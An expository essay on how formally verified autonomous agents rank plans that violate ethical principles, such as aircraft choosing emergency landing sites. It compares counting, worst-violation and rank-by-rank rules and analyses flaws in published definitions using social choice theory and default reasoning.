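# Ranking Violations of Ethical Principles in Formally Verified Machine Decisions

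## Plans, principles and the need for a ranking

Machine ethics is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how machines can follow ethical norms when making decisions. Designers can settle this in advance for many machines. An industrial robot, for example, is strong enough to injure a person, but it works in a closed-off space that only trained staff may enter. Driverless cars and care robots, however, share their space with the public, and their designers cannot foresee every situation. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik distinguish implicitly ethical machines, which behave well by design and make no moral judgements of their own, from explicitly ethical machines, which compare their options by ethical criteria while they run. Dennis and Slavkovik prefer implicitly ethical machines, because engineers can examine the moral choices during development,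 but they see explicit reasoning as the only option where the setting is too complex or unpredictable.

One common design for explicit reasoning separates making plans from judging them. A planner, such as a route-finding program, proposes several plans, which are courses of action the machine can choose, such as landing sites or routes. The planner labels each plan with the principles it violates, which are ethical constraints such as "do not harm people". A decision rule then picks a plan by comparing the labels, which requires no understanding of people or harm. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) presents such a rule as a short C routine that reads only whether an action violates a given property and what priority that property has.

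If some plan violates no ethical principle, the machine can follow it. Sometimes every plan violates at least one, and then the machine needs a rule for deciding which is least bad. Researchers have proposed several such rules, and these can give different answers in the same emergency.

### Absolute bars and soft constraints

The simplest way to build a principle into a machine is to forbid the machine from executing any plan that violates it. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 paper on unmanned aircraft by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, reports Turilli's argument for this approach. People can disregard an ethical norm and face the punishment. The threat of punishment does not deter a machine, so the norm has to block the forbidden action before the machine carries it out.

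Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, designed a module along these lines for military robots. Their governor checks each lethal response the robot's planning software proposes. If the response breaks a constraint, the governor replaces it with the "null response", so the robot does not fire, and notifies the planning software so that it can look for another plan. One advantage of such constraints, as Nallur (2020) points out in the survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, is that if the machine satisfies the constraint, it is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state.

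However, the governor relies on the null response being permissible, as it is when a robot holds its fire. An aircraft running out of fuel has no such option, because it will come down somewhere whatever its software decides. Absolute bars only separate permitted plans from forbidden ones, so if they forbid every plan, they give no guidance on which is worse.

Dennis and colleagues therefore treat principles as soft constraints. Their agent may violate a principle, but only when no available plan is more ethical. All the principles stay in force, including those that the chosen plan violates. In an example from Drechsler and Plump, an attacker asks a machine where a person is. A true answer would endanger the person's life, and a false one would violate truthfulness. Protection of life has priority 100 and truthfulness has priority 50, so the program selects the false answer. It has no built-in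 exception that permits lying to save a life, and its output can still record the lie as a violation.

A single design can contain both kinds of principle. Drechsler and Plump let the designer mark a property, such as non-discrimination, as "hard". This is weaker than an absolute bar, because the framework rejects an action that breaks a hard property only when some alternative breaks none. If every action breaks one, the framework reports that no admissible action exists. But when two actions both break a hard property, the published comparison routine still compares their violations priority by priority. A designer who starts with bars may therefore still need a ranking for cases where every action breaks one. Outside formal methods, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, also combines a few hard constraints with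 a larger set of priorities that the model should weigh by judgement, without a formal rule.

### Violation sets, severity ranks and policies

Under soft constraints, a plan may violate some principles, and the set of principles it violates is its violation set. A severity rank is a number that expresses how bad it is to violate a principle, with higher numbers for worse violations. Dennis and colleagues define ranks this way, though one code listing in the same paper reverses the order. An ethical policy is the list of principles together with their severity ranks. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) formally defines an ethical policy as a pair ⟨E, ≥⟩, where E is a finite set of principles and ≥ is a total order on E that allows ties. "Total" means that for any two principles, violating one is worse than violating the other, or the two violations are equally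 bad.

The ranks only give an order. Drechsler and Plump note of their own numbers that a property with priority 100 is not twice as valuable as one with priority 50. The violation sets are also coarse. Dennis and colleagues record whether a plan violates a principle but not to what degree, and their planner also attaches a principle to a plan that only risks violating it.

Someone must also work out what counts as a violation in a given situation. Moving an aircraft ten metres to the left may endanger people when it is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. The 2013 prototype therefore has a separate list of concrete outcomes and their ranks for each phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing. The decision rule takes the resulting labels as given. Dennis and Slavkovik observe that work on machine ethics generally assumes that the machine has such complex information, but seldom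 states this assumption.

### An aircraft low on fuel

Dennis and colleagues developed their test scenarios from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one of them an unmanned aircraft receives a "fuel low" alert and has to land, but cannot find a safe landing site. The planner returns three plans:

- Land in a field with overhead power lines. This violates "do not cause damage to critical infrastructure" (rank 4), "do not collide with objects on ground" (rank 3), the 500-foot low-flying rule (rank 2) and "do not damage own aircraft" (rank 1).
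- Land in a field with people. This violates "do not collide with people" (rank 5) and the 500-foot rule (rank 2).
- Land on an empty public road. This violates "do not cause damage to critical infrastructure" (rank 4) and the 500-foot rule (rank 2).

Each principle has a different rank, so the ranks alone identify the violation sets: {4,3,2,1} for the power lines, {5,2} for the people and {4,2} for the road. All three plans break the 500-foot rule, so a governor that treated this rule as absolute would reject all of them.

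Four rules for ranking the plans use different parts of this information. Under the counting rule, the plan that violates fewer principles is better, regardless of which principles they are. The worst-violation rule compares plans only by the most serious principle each one violates. The inclusion rule ranks one plan above another only if the second violates every principle the first does and at least one more. Rank-by-rank counting first compares the number of violations at the highest severity rank, and moves down a rank only when the counts are equal.

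| Rule | Ranking of the three landing sites |
|---|---|
| Counting rule | Road and people tie; power lines last |
| Worst-violation rule | Road and power lines tie; people last |
| Inclusion rule | Road above power lines; people unranked against either |
| Rank-by-rank counting | Road first, power lines second, people last |

The agent in the 2013 paper chooses the road. Rank-by-rank counting separates the road from the field with people at rank 5. The road and the power lines each have one violation at rank 4, so rank-by-rank counting separates them at rank 3. The counting rule does not distinguish the road from the field with people, since a collision with people and damage to infrastructure each add one to the total. The worst-violation rule keeps the aircraft away from the people, but it does not count the two extra violations at the power lines.

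The rules disagree more sharply if the road is unavailable, say because of traffic. The counting rule then selects the field with people, which involves two violations, over the power lines, which involve four. The worst-violation rule and rank-by-rank counting both select the power lines, and the inclusion rule gives no answer.

Second-best plans matter because the best plan can fail. In another of the paper's scenarios, an intruder aircraft approaches head-on. The unmanned aircraft first turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans. A left turn breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2), a return to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4), and an emergency landing carries that same risk and violates two further principles. The agent turns left. The intruder matches the manoeuvre, so the agent returns to base, the next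 plan in the order. If the rule identified only the best plan, the agent would have to start again at this point.

### What formal verification is

Researchers in this field want an exact rule partly because they want to prove that a machine follows it. Dennis and Fisher use "verification" to mean establishing that a system conforms to its specified requirements. Formal verification does this mathematically, typically with logic. Engineers write the requirement as a logical formula and show that a formal description of the system satisfies it. Model checking does this automatically. Engineers build a model that defines all the possible executions of the system, and a program called a model checker searches them for one that violates the formula. If it finds none, the property holds in every execution of the model, whereas a test covers only the runs that somebody thought to try. For an ethical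 agent, the property is roughly "whenever the agent selects a plan, no better plan was available", which a model checker cannot check until someone supplies a ranking that defines "better". The result also depends on what the agent believes. In a later journal article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) say that their agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

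### Principles in the place of voters

Ranking plans by several principles resembles an older problem in social choice theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as the study of collective decision procedures, which turn individual inputs such as votes, preferences or levels of welfare into a collective output such as a winning candidate or a ranking of policies. If principles take the place of voters and plans take the place of candidates, a rule for finding the least bad plan becomes a voting method. When the inputs are levels of welfare, principles take the place of the people whose welfare is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes several studies that make this kind of substitution, putting criteria in place of people within the framework that the economist Kenneth Arrow built for collective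 choice.

On this reading, each principle is a ballot that ranks all plans that respect it joint first and all plans that violate it joint last. In the low-fuel case, "do not collide with people" ranks the road and the power lines above the field with people. "Do not cause damage to critical infrastructure" ranks the field with people above the other two plans, and the 500-foot rule ties all three. A majority vote on each pair of plans then gives the same result as the counting rule. The road and the field with people tie at one ballot each, the road beats the power lines by two to none, and the field with people beats the power lines by three to one. The two methods always agree, because with two-level ballots the margin between two plans equals the difference in their number of violations.

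The analogy has a limit. Arrow required a voting method to handle every possible combination of preferences, because nobody knows in advance what people will prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Hurley objected that this requirement is out of place for moral criteria, because a moral criterion can rank given alternatives in only one way. The objection has less force for a machine. Its principles stay fixed, but the planner may return plans with many different combinations of violations, and the rule has to handle all of them.

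Social choice theorists judge voting methods by the conditions they satisfy, and four of these conditions are useful for ranking plans. Completeness requires that, for any two plans, either one ranks above the other or they tie. Transitivity requires that if plan A is at least as good as plan B, and B is at least as good as plan C, then A is at least as good as C. The Pareto condition requires that plan A rank above plan B whenever A's violations are a proper subset of B's. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same when voters exchange ballots, so that no voter, or in this case no principle, counts for more than another.

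This version of the Pareto condition is stronger than the one in Arrow's theorem, which applies only when every voter strictly prefers one candidate to the other. With principles as the voters, one plan would have to violate every principle on the list and the other none. Arrow's version could never apply in the low-fuel case, because the 500-foot rule ties all three plans. The stronger version does apply, and the worst-violation rule fails it by tying the road with the power lines. Rank-by-rank counting deliberately gives up anonymity between ranks, since its designers want a collision with people to count for more than damage to the aircraft.

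## Gravest violations first, then the number

Rank-by-rank counting compares plans at the highest severity rank first, and uses lower ranks only to break ties. Dennis and colleagues gave their aircraft agent a rule of this kind, and one of their scenarios shows why they did not simply count violations. An unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, runway lights stand on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner returns three routes:

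- Turn left. This risks damage to the aircraft itself (rank 1) and a collision with airport hardware (rank 2).
- Turn right. This risks damage to the aircraft itself (rank 1) and a collision with people (rank 3).
- Continue straight on. This risks a collision with a manned aircraft (rank 4).

The counting rule selects the straight route, because hitting the manned aircraft is one violation and each turn involves two. The agent in the paper turns left because it compares the gravest violations first, which eliminates the straight route at rank 4 and the right turn at rank 3.

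### Arguments for the rule

The rule can compare any two plans. It lists the number of violations each plan commits at each rank, starting with the highest. The left turn has the list (0, 0, 1, 1), the right turn (0, 1, 0, 1) and the straight route (1, 0, 0, 0). The better plan is the one with the smaller number at the first position where the lists differ. If the lists are identical, the plans tie. The comparison works like alphabetical order, so the rankings cannot form a cycle. Dennis and colleagues describe the result as a total order over plans, though two different plans can tie.

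This guarantee holds only if the policy ranks every principle against every other. The 2013 prototype has a complete list for each phase of flight and assumes that the aircraft is in one phase at a time. Dennis and colleagues describe what could happen if two phases overlapped and one ranked only principles φ1 and φ2 while the other ranked only φ1 and φ3. Neither list would compare φ2 with φ3, so the agent could not rank a plan that violates φ2 against one that violates φ3.

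People can also read the policy, which has four lines for the brake failure. Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration have to certify safety-critical machines, and certification is the key motivation for Dennis and colleagues. Dennis and Slavkovik ask how to build an ethical machine so that a regulator can determine whether it behaves as its makers describe. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) object that multi-objective optimisation, which searches mathematically for a good balance among several goals, makes a system harder to inspect and verify. They argue that people may put up with a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation, but are less likely to accept a machine that violates their privacy and cannot explain why. Even explicit rules can become complicated. Dennis and Fisher mention a fairly simple case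 study with GenEth, a system that learns from the judgements of professional ethicists, in which the resulting principle divides the possible choices into 13 regions.

A reader who knows that higher numbers mean worse violations can easily spot some errors in a short list. For example, the code listing for the brake failure numbers the principles in reverse, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for a collision with a manned aircraft. A program that applied the published plan order to this list would send the aircraft straight on, because it would treat a single violation at rank 1 as the mildest option.

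The third argument is that with a ranking, the designer doesn't have to write exceptions. Dennis and colleagues point out that society expects a human pilot to disregard the Rules of the Air when necessary to save lives. A designer could write this into the rules as an exception, but would then need to consider every pair of principles that might conflict. The illustrative policy in *Formal Raising* by Drechsler and Plump has eight properties, which makes 28 pairs. With a ranking, the designer writes each principle once, without mentioning the others, and the exceptions follow from the order. In one of Drechsler and Plump's examples, a machine holds confidential information that somebody needs in an emergency. Avoiding serious harm has priority 90 and privacy has priority 40, so the machine discloses the information, although no line of the policy mentions emergencies. An institution that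 values privacy more highly can raise its priority without changing the program.

Only some of these arguments favour rank-by-rank counting over its rivals. A strict order of principles is just as easy to read, and any rule that compares violation sets produces exceptions without anyone writing them in. Unlike its rivals, rank-by-rank counting lets designers give two principles the same rank and still get an answer in every case. Drechsler and Plump describe a total priority order as transparent but possibly too rigid, and suggest that later versions may need context-dependent priorities, partial orders or thresholds.

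### The plan order in Ethan

Dennis and colleagues implemented their rule in Ethan, an agent programming language that extends Gwendolen. An Ethan agent normally follows plans that programmers wrote in advance, which the designers assume are ethical. If no plan is available, or a plan has failed, the agent requests new ones from an external planner. It sends the planner its current goal and the principles relevant to the situation, but not their ranks, because the designers wanted to keep the policy private. The agent then carries out the most ethical plan it has not yet tried for that goal.

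The 2013 paper describes the agent as favouring plans that violate the fewest principles, "both in number and in gravity", and Dennis and Fisher use the same phrase in their 2024 paper. This phrase does not settle the brake failure, where the straight route is best in number and the left turn is best in gravity. The formal definition therefore matters. It takes two plans, p1 and p2, with violation sets S1 and S2. Plan p1 is more ethical than p2 if at least one of two clauses holds:

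1. S2 contains a principle whose rank is higher than the rank of every principle in S2.
2. For some rank i, S1 contains fewer principles of rank i than S2 does, and for each principle in S1 with a higher rank k "there is exactly one concern in S2 of the same rank k".

If neither clause holds, the plans are equally ethical.

Clause 1 mentions S2 twice, and the second mention should evidently be S1. As printed, the clause can never hold, because no principle ranks higher than itself. With the correction, it holds when the worst violation in S2 is graver than every violation in S1. The misprint is harmless because clause 2 already covers this case. Let i be the highest rank in S2. If S1 contains nothing of rank i or above, it has fewer principles of rank i than S2, and neither set has any of higher rank, so clause 2 makes p1 better.

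Clause 2 has a more serious fault, because it can make each of two plans more ethical than the other. Suppose that two principles share rank 5. Let {5,5} be a plan that violates both, and {5,1} a plan that violates one of them and a principle of rank 1. At rank 5, {5,1} has one violation and {5,5} has two, so clause 2 makes {5,1} better. At rank 1, however, {5,5} has no violation and {5,1} has one. The clause then requires, for each rank-5 principle in {5,5}, that {5,1} contain exactly one principle of rank 5. This condition holds for both principles, so clause 2 also makes {5,5} better.

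The same wording produces false ties. The plan {5,5} should be better than {5,5,1}, which adds a minor violation to the same grave ones. But {5,5,1} contains two principles of rank 5 rather than exactly one, so clause 2 does not apply and the plans count as equally ethical.

Dennis and colleagues probably meant a one-to-one pairing, in which each higher-ranked principle in S1 has its own partner of the same rank in S2. The two rank-5 violations in {5,5} cannot both pair with the single one in {5,1}, so the contradiction disappears. A simpler repair is to compare counts. Let n(p, r) be the number of principles of rank r that plan p violates. Then:

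- p1 is better than p2 if there is a rank i such that n(p1, i) < n(p2, i), and n(p1, k) = n(p2, k) for every rank k above i.
- The plans tie if n(p1, r) = n(p2, r) at every rank r.

A lower rank matters only if the counts are equal at every higher rank. The repaired rule ranks {5,1} above {5,5} because {5,1} has fewer violations at rank 5, and the comparison stops there. It ranks {5,5} above {5,5,1} because the counts are equal at rank 5 and {5,5} has fewer violations at rank 1.

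The original wording fails only when principles share a rank and another principle ranks below them, which never happens in the three published scenarios. In the brake failure and low-fuel cases, every principle has its own rank. In the intruder case, the turn-right rule and the 500-foot rule share rank 2, but no principle ranks lower. The repaired rule would therefore lead to the same choices as those published. But these choices are weak evidence for the "number" half of the rule, because no plan in these scenarios violates two principles of the same rank. A longer policy would probably need shared ranks, because its designers would have to rank many principles of similar importance.

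### The same rule in default reasoning

Researchers had defined the repaired rule two decades earlier for default reasoning, which deals with rules of thumb, such as "birds fly", that people presume to hold unless they learn otherwise. When new information conflicts with several defaults, a reasoner must decide which to give up, much as a machine must decide which principles to violate. Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues (1993), in *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*, and Lehmann (1995), in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, arrived at the same method independently, according to *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*.

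Lehmann judges how serious it is to violate a set of defaults by two criteria, the number of defaults in the set and the seriousness of each. Each criterion gives a complete ranking with ties, and using one to break the other's ties also gives a complete ranking. Lehmann puts seriousness first, so violating two low-ranked defaults is less serious than violating one high-ranked default. The formal definition counts the violated defaults at each rank and compares the counts from the highest rank down, stopping at the first difference.

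Benferhat and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call the "drowning effect". Several earlier methods dealt with a conflict by discarding every statement below a certain priority, including statements unrelated to it. The worst-violation rule has a similar defect, which is why it ties the road with the power lines in the low-fuel case. Lehmann shows that an older method called rational closure also compares sets only by the gravest default each violates. Rank-by-rank counting agrees with rational closure wherever rational closure ranks one set above another, and can separate sets that rational closure leaves tied.

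Lehmann's reason for putting seriousness first does not carry over to ethics. In default reasoning, a specific rule outranks a general one because it describes an exception, as "penguins do not fly" does to "birds fly", so the ranks follow from the logical content of the rules. In ethics, somebody has to judge that a collision with people is worse than damage to infrastructure, because this cannot be calculated in the same way. The work on defaults supports the claim that seriousness and number combine into a consistent ranking, but it does not show that the ranking is morally right.

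Lehmann found that the method is very sensitive to how people write the defaults, and considers this probably a drawback. If the defaults are "p is true" and "q is true", a reasoner who learns that p is false still presumes q. Adding the default "p and q are either both true or both false", which already follows from the first two, changes this. If q is true, the facts violate the first default and the new one. If q is false, they violate the first two. Both cases involve two violations, so the reasoner no longer presumes q.

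Ethical policies have the same problem. Suppose "do not damage property" and "do not harm animals" share a rank, and one plan violates the first while another violates the second, so the plans tie. If the designer splits the first principle into "do not damage vehicles" and "do not damage buildings", at the same rank, a plan that damages both a vehicle and a building now loses by two violations to one, although the damage is no worse than before. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge the difficulty in their 2018 paper. Ethan treats collisions with people and collisions with aircraft as separate matters, though both concern safety, and the field lacks an account of what should count as a single ethical feature. Rank-by-rank counting limits the effect, since splitting a principle cannot overturn a difference at a higher rank.

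### Looser summaries and a cycle

Dennis and colleagues developed the framework further in their 2016 journal article. Its definitions of a principle and a policy, which Dennis and Fisher repeat, allow principles to share ranks. They also include a placeholder principle that is always satisfied, ranked so that violating any real principle is strictly worse. Some later summaries of the plan order have problems when principles share a rank.

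Dennis and Slavkovik write that Ethan favours plans that violate lower-priority principles and, where two plans violate principles of the same priority, the plan that violates the fewest. On the most natural reading, the agent compares the worst violation of each plan and, if these are equally grave, compares the total numbers. This rule gives a complete and consistent ranking, but it differs from the repaired rule's. For example, {5,4} and {5,1,1} tie on their worst violation, so this rule selects {5,4}, which has two violations instead of three. The repaired rule selects {5,1,1} because it has no violation at rank 4. Once the worst violations tie, the rule in the summary counts a violation of rank 4 the same as a violation of rank 1.

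Under the summary, {1,1} is better than {4} without the rank-5 violation. Adding that violation to both plans reverses their order, although a violation they share is no reason to prefer either.

A rule can avoid such reversals by ignoring whatever both plans violate. Dennis summarises the plan order this way in two sets of slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* (2021) and *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (2023): one plan is worse than another if it violates a principle and the other violates none, if its worst unshared violation is graver than the other's, or if those two violations are equally grave and it violates more principles in total.

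When principles share ranks, this procedure can rank plans in a cycle. Suppose principles a, b and c share a grave rank, and x, y and z share a light one. Plan A violates {a, b}, plan B violates {c, x, y} and plan C violates {a, x, y, z}.

| Plans compared | Violations in common | Violations that remain | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | None | {a, b} and {c, x, y} | A: the worst tie, and it has two violations to three |
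| B and C | x, y | {c} and {a, z} | B: the worst tie, and it has three violations to four |
| C and A | a | {x, y, z} and {b} | C: its worst remaining violation is light |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Counting only the unshared violations in the last step gives the same result, because discarding the shared ones subtracts the same number from both plans.

This means that no plan is least bad. Whichever plan the agent selects, a better one was available, so no choice could satisfy the property that researchers want to verify. If a program goes through the list of plans and keeps the winner of each comparison, its ethical choice depends on the order of the list. It ends with C if the order is A, B, C, with A if the order is B, C, A, and with B if the order is C, A, B.

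The problem is the last step, which counts grave and light violations alike. When the procedure compares A with C, the grave violation b decides the result, but when it compares A with B, b counts the same as x or y. The repaired rule counts grave and light violations separately throughout. It ranks B first, C second and A last, because A has two grave violations and the others have one each, and C has one more light violation than B.

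The cycle can occur only when principles share a rank. If every principle has its own rank, the worst remaining violations can never tie, so the total number never matters and the procedure becomes a strict priority rule. The example on the slides, in which killing is worse than stealing and stealing is worse than lying, has no shared ranks and so no cycle. The cycle also depends on reading three short bullet points as a complete procedure. Read that way, the summary has a fault, but the 2016 definition and the Ethan program may not share it.

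### Formal Raising

Drechsler and Plump give a formula that avoids these problems. Their proposal, Formal Raising, builds on "model raising", the idea that an AI model should acquire values alongside its abilities instead of at the end of training. Formal Raising adds properties that a program can check. Developers could use the results to produce training examples, and the finished system could use the same checks to choose between actions.

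The policy consists of properties P₁ to Pₙ. Each property Pᵢ has a priority πᵢ and a mark that shows whether it is hard. For an action a, the value vᵢ(a) is 1 if a violates Pᵢ and 0 if it does not. The number of violations at priority level Π is

V_Π(a) = Σ vᵢ(a), summing over all properties with πᵢ = Π.

To compare actions a and b, let Π* be the highest priority at which their violation counts differ. Action a is better than b exactly when V_Π*(a) < V_Π*(b). The counts are therefore equal at every priority above Π*, a condition missing from the 2013 wording.

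When the attacker asks where a person is, Π* is 100, because only the true answer endangers a life, and the program never reaches truthfulness. Drechsler and Plump also extend the formula to sequences of actions. A property can then require, for example, that help follow within a fixed number of steps after the machine detects a threat to life. The program checks each sequence against such properties and compares the violations as before.

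If two actions have the same number of violations at every priority, the program reports a tie. A person can then choose, the designers can add a property, or the system can use a non-ethical aim such as speed. Drechsler and Plump reject arbitrary tie-breaking because it would give a false impression of ethical certainty. They describe tied actions as satisfying exactly the same properties, which is accurate for their sample policy because every property in it has a different priority. If properties shared a priority, the program would also report a tie between actions that violate different properties. A person reviewing such a tie would need to see which properties each action violates, because the designers may have judged those properties equally important or may not have compared them.

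Before comparing priorities, the program checks whether each action violates a hard property. If only one does, the program selects the other. In the published code, non-discrimination has priority 80 and is hard, while protection of life has priority 100 and is not. If one action discriminates but endangers nobody, and the only alternative endangers a life without discriminating, the program selects the action that endangers a life. It would do so even if that action also violated every other property in the code by causing serious harm, violating someone's autonomy, involving a lie and disclosing private information.

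Such a choice could arise in a hospital program that can find the safe dose of a drug only by considering a patient's ancestry. If the software labels any use of ancestry as discrimination, the program would choose the standard dose, even if the software also labels that dose as endangering the patient's life.

Drechsler and Plump justify hard constraints with a milder example, in which a discriminatory action avoids a minor inconvenience, and they worry that a comparison based on priorities alone might trade one against the other. This could not happen with the numbers in their code, because non-discrimination has priority 80 and minor inconvenience is not on the list. The hard mark changes decisions only when non-discrimination conflicts with one of the two properties with higher priorities, protection of life and the avoidance of serious harm. In those cases, it makes the machine accept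 danger to life or serious harm in order to avoid discrimination.

Suppose a second hard property is added and both actions in the original conflict violate it. Each action now has a hard violation, so the program compares them by the ordinary priorities. It selects the discriminatory action because protection of life has the highest priority. As in Dennis and Slavkovik's summary, a violation common to both actions has reversed the result.

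The designers could solve the original conflict by making protection of life hard as well. Both actions would then violate a hard property, and the priorities would favour life. The designers could also remove the hard mark from non-discrimination. Drechsler and Plump present their numbers as an illustration, not as a universal ethical truth, so the example does not refute their method. It does weaken the argument from readability, because even though the policy is only six lines of code, its most surprising consequence depends on one true-or-false entry in each of two lines.

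Dennis and Fisher describe a similar surprise with a different kind of ethical rule. They programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The home had to evacuate people from a fire in the dark. Having the lights on counted as slightly bad (−1) because it uses resources, and people being safe counted as very good (+10). People needed the lights to get to safety, so the lights were a bad means to a good end, and the program ruled out the evacuation. Each score looked reasonable on its own, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem. They conclude that it is not enough for the people affected by a system to read and approve its rules.

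## Counting violations and adding weights

Rank-by-rank counting requires someone to judge which principles are more important, and designers may be unable to defend that judgement. The counting rule needs no such judgement because it treats every principle as equally important.

### The case for counting

Suppose a design team agrees on ten principles but cannot show that any of them matters more than another. If the team ranks them anyway, the machine's choices will depend on a preference that nobody can justify. Choosing the plan with the fewest violations avoids this. It is also the best choice on the available evidence if each violation is bad to some degree, the badness adds up, and the team has no more reason to expect a very bad violation from one principle than from another. The expected badness of a violation is then the same number, m, for every principle, so a plan with k violations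 has an expected badness of k × m, which is lowest for the plan with the fewest violations.

Dennis and colleagues mention a similar, earlier approach by Visser, Thangarajah and Harland (2011). The agent has several unranked desires and scores each plan by the number of desires the plan satisfies.

The argument fails once the team knows something about the relative importance of its principles, because some violations are then expected to be worse than others.

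### Three conditions that force the count

A theorem from economics shows exactly what the counting rule assumes. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, compared sets of options by how much freedom they offer the person choosing. They proved that any ranking that satisfies three plausible conditions must follow what they call the "naive principle of simply counting" the options. The proof does not depend on what the sets contain, so it also applies to violation sets if "offers more freedom" becomes "is worse". The conditions are then:

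1. **Equal single violations.** Two plans that each violate exactly one principle tie.
2. **Monotonicity.** A plan that violates two principles is worse than a plan that violates only one of those two.
3. **Independence.** Adding the same new violation to two plans does not change how they compare.

The ranking must also be transitive. The first step of the proof shows that violation sets of the same size tie. For example, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} differ in one principle. The first condition makes {a} and {b} tie. Independence preserves the tie when c and then d are added to both sets, so {a, c, d} ties with {b, c, d}. Exchanging one principle at a time can turn any set of three into any other. Each exchange produces a tie, so by transitivity the first set ties with the last.

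The second step shows that larger sets are worse. By monotonicity, {a, b} is worse than {a}. Adding the same principles to both sets shows that an extra violation always makes a plan worse. Suppose plan A violates five principles and plan B violates three. Any three of A's violations tie with B's three, and A's other two make it worse. The ranking therefore depends only on the number of violations.

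A person always has at least one option, but a plan may violate nothing. Extending independence to the empty set covers this case. Since {a, b} is worse than {a}, removing a from both sets shows that {b} is worse than no violation.

*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) gives a shorter derivation of a similar rule, which ranks alternatives by how many of their components reach a sufficient level. It replaces the first and third conditions with anonymity, which it describes as arguably more natural in its setting. For plans, anonymity means that no principle counts for more than another. Two violation sets of the same size differ only in which principles they contain, so they tie immediately under anonymity. This version makes the main assumption easier to see, because anyone who accepts anonymity must also accept that colliding with a person is no worse than damaging the aircraft.

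### The collision that counting selects

The brake failure shows the problem with this assumption. The counting rule selects the collision with the manned aircraft, {4}, over the left turn, {1,2}, and the right turn, {1,3}. It would do so no matter how many people were on board, because the collision would still count as one violation.

The theorem helps to locate the mistake. By the first condition, {4} ties with {1}, which is damage to the unmanned aircraft alone. By monotonicity, {1,2} is worse than {1}, so by transitivity it is also worse than {4}, and the left turn ranks as worse than the collision. Giving up independence would not prevent this result, because the derivation doesn't use it. Monotonicity is hard to reject, since here it means only that damaging the aircraft and the runway lights is worse than damaging the aircraft alone. The first condition is the one to reject, and rank-by-rank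 counting drops it while keeping the other two.

This does not refute the argument from ignorance, because the aircraft's designers know that hitting an occupied aircraft is worse than breaking runway lights. But designers usually know something of this kind, so the argument seldom applies to a whole policy.

The counting rule's decisions also depend heavily on how designers word the principles. Splitting one principle into several can change any decision under this rule, but has a limited effect under rank-by-rank counting. Suppose the designers replace "do not collide with manned aircraft" with three principles that separately protect the other aircraft, its crew and its passengers. Going straight on now involves three violations and each turn involves two, so the counting rule rejects the collision. It still doesn't distinguish between turning left, towards the runway lights, and turning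 right, towards the person.

Counting options raises a similar problem, because two options may not differ in any way that matters. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) measure a person's freedom by the outcomes that person can bring about, and group outcomes if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference he or she might have. A designer could similarly merge principles that every plan either respects together or violates together. Two principles that only partly overlap would still count as two violations whenever a plan violated both.

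### Weights that reproduce the ranks

Splitting a principle into three gives it three times as much influence. A weighted sum lets designers set each principle's influence directly. Each principle has a positive weight, and a plan's penalty is the total weight of the principles it violates. The plan with the lowest penalty is best. The counting rule is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

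The three landing sites in the low-fuel case show how much depends on the weights.

| Weights for ranks 1 to 5 | Road {4,2} | Power lines {4,3,2,1} | People {5,2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 10 | 15 | 18 |

The second row uses the severity ranks as weights, which is an easy mistake. The road now has the lowest total, but the field with people has a lower total than the power lines. If traffic blocked the road, the aircraft would land among people. Doubling the weight at each rank gives the same order as rank-by-rank counting.

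Doubling works because each weight exceeds the sum of all the lower ones. For example, 16 is more than 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15. The highest rank at which two plans differ therefore determines which plan has the higher total. Any violations above that rank are common to both plans and add the same amount to each total. At that rank, only one plan has a violation, and its weight is more than the other plan could add by violating every lower-ranked principle.

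The condition is also necessary if the weights have to work for every possible pair of plans. If a principle's weight did not exceed the total of the lower weights, a plan that violated only that principle would have a weighted sum no higher than that of a plan that violated all the lower-ranked ones, so the sum would not rank the graver violation as worse.

When principles share ranks, each weight must exceed the total weight of all the principles at lower ranks. Suppose a policy has three principles at rank 1, two at rank 2 and one at rank 3. Weights of 1, 4 and 12 work, because 4 is more than 3 × 1, and 12 is more than 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 11. Doubling the weight at each rank would give 1, 2 and 4, so three violations at rank 1 would outweigh one at rank 2.

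Designers therefore have to check the weights whenever they extend the policy. If they add a fourth principle at rank 1 and leave the weights at 1, 4 and 12, a plan that violates all four rank 1 principles ties with a plan that violates one principle at rank 2. Designers who count violations rank by rank don't have to make this adjustment.

### Where finite weights run out

Suitable weights always exist for an ethical policy, because the policy is a finite list of principles and a plan violates each one at most once. This no longer holds if the program counts every occurrence of a violation and there is no limit to how many can occur. Let a minor violation have weight w and a grave one weight W. However large W is, a plan with more than W/w minor violations has a greater total weight than a plan with one grave violation.

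An infinite weight does not solve the problem, because a plan with one grave violation and a plan with two would both have infinite total weight and would tie. Rank-by-rank counting avoids both problems by never adding counts from different ranks together.

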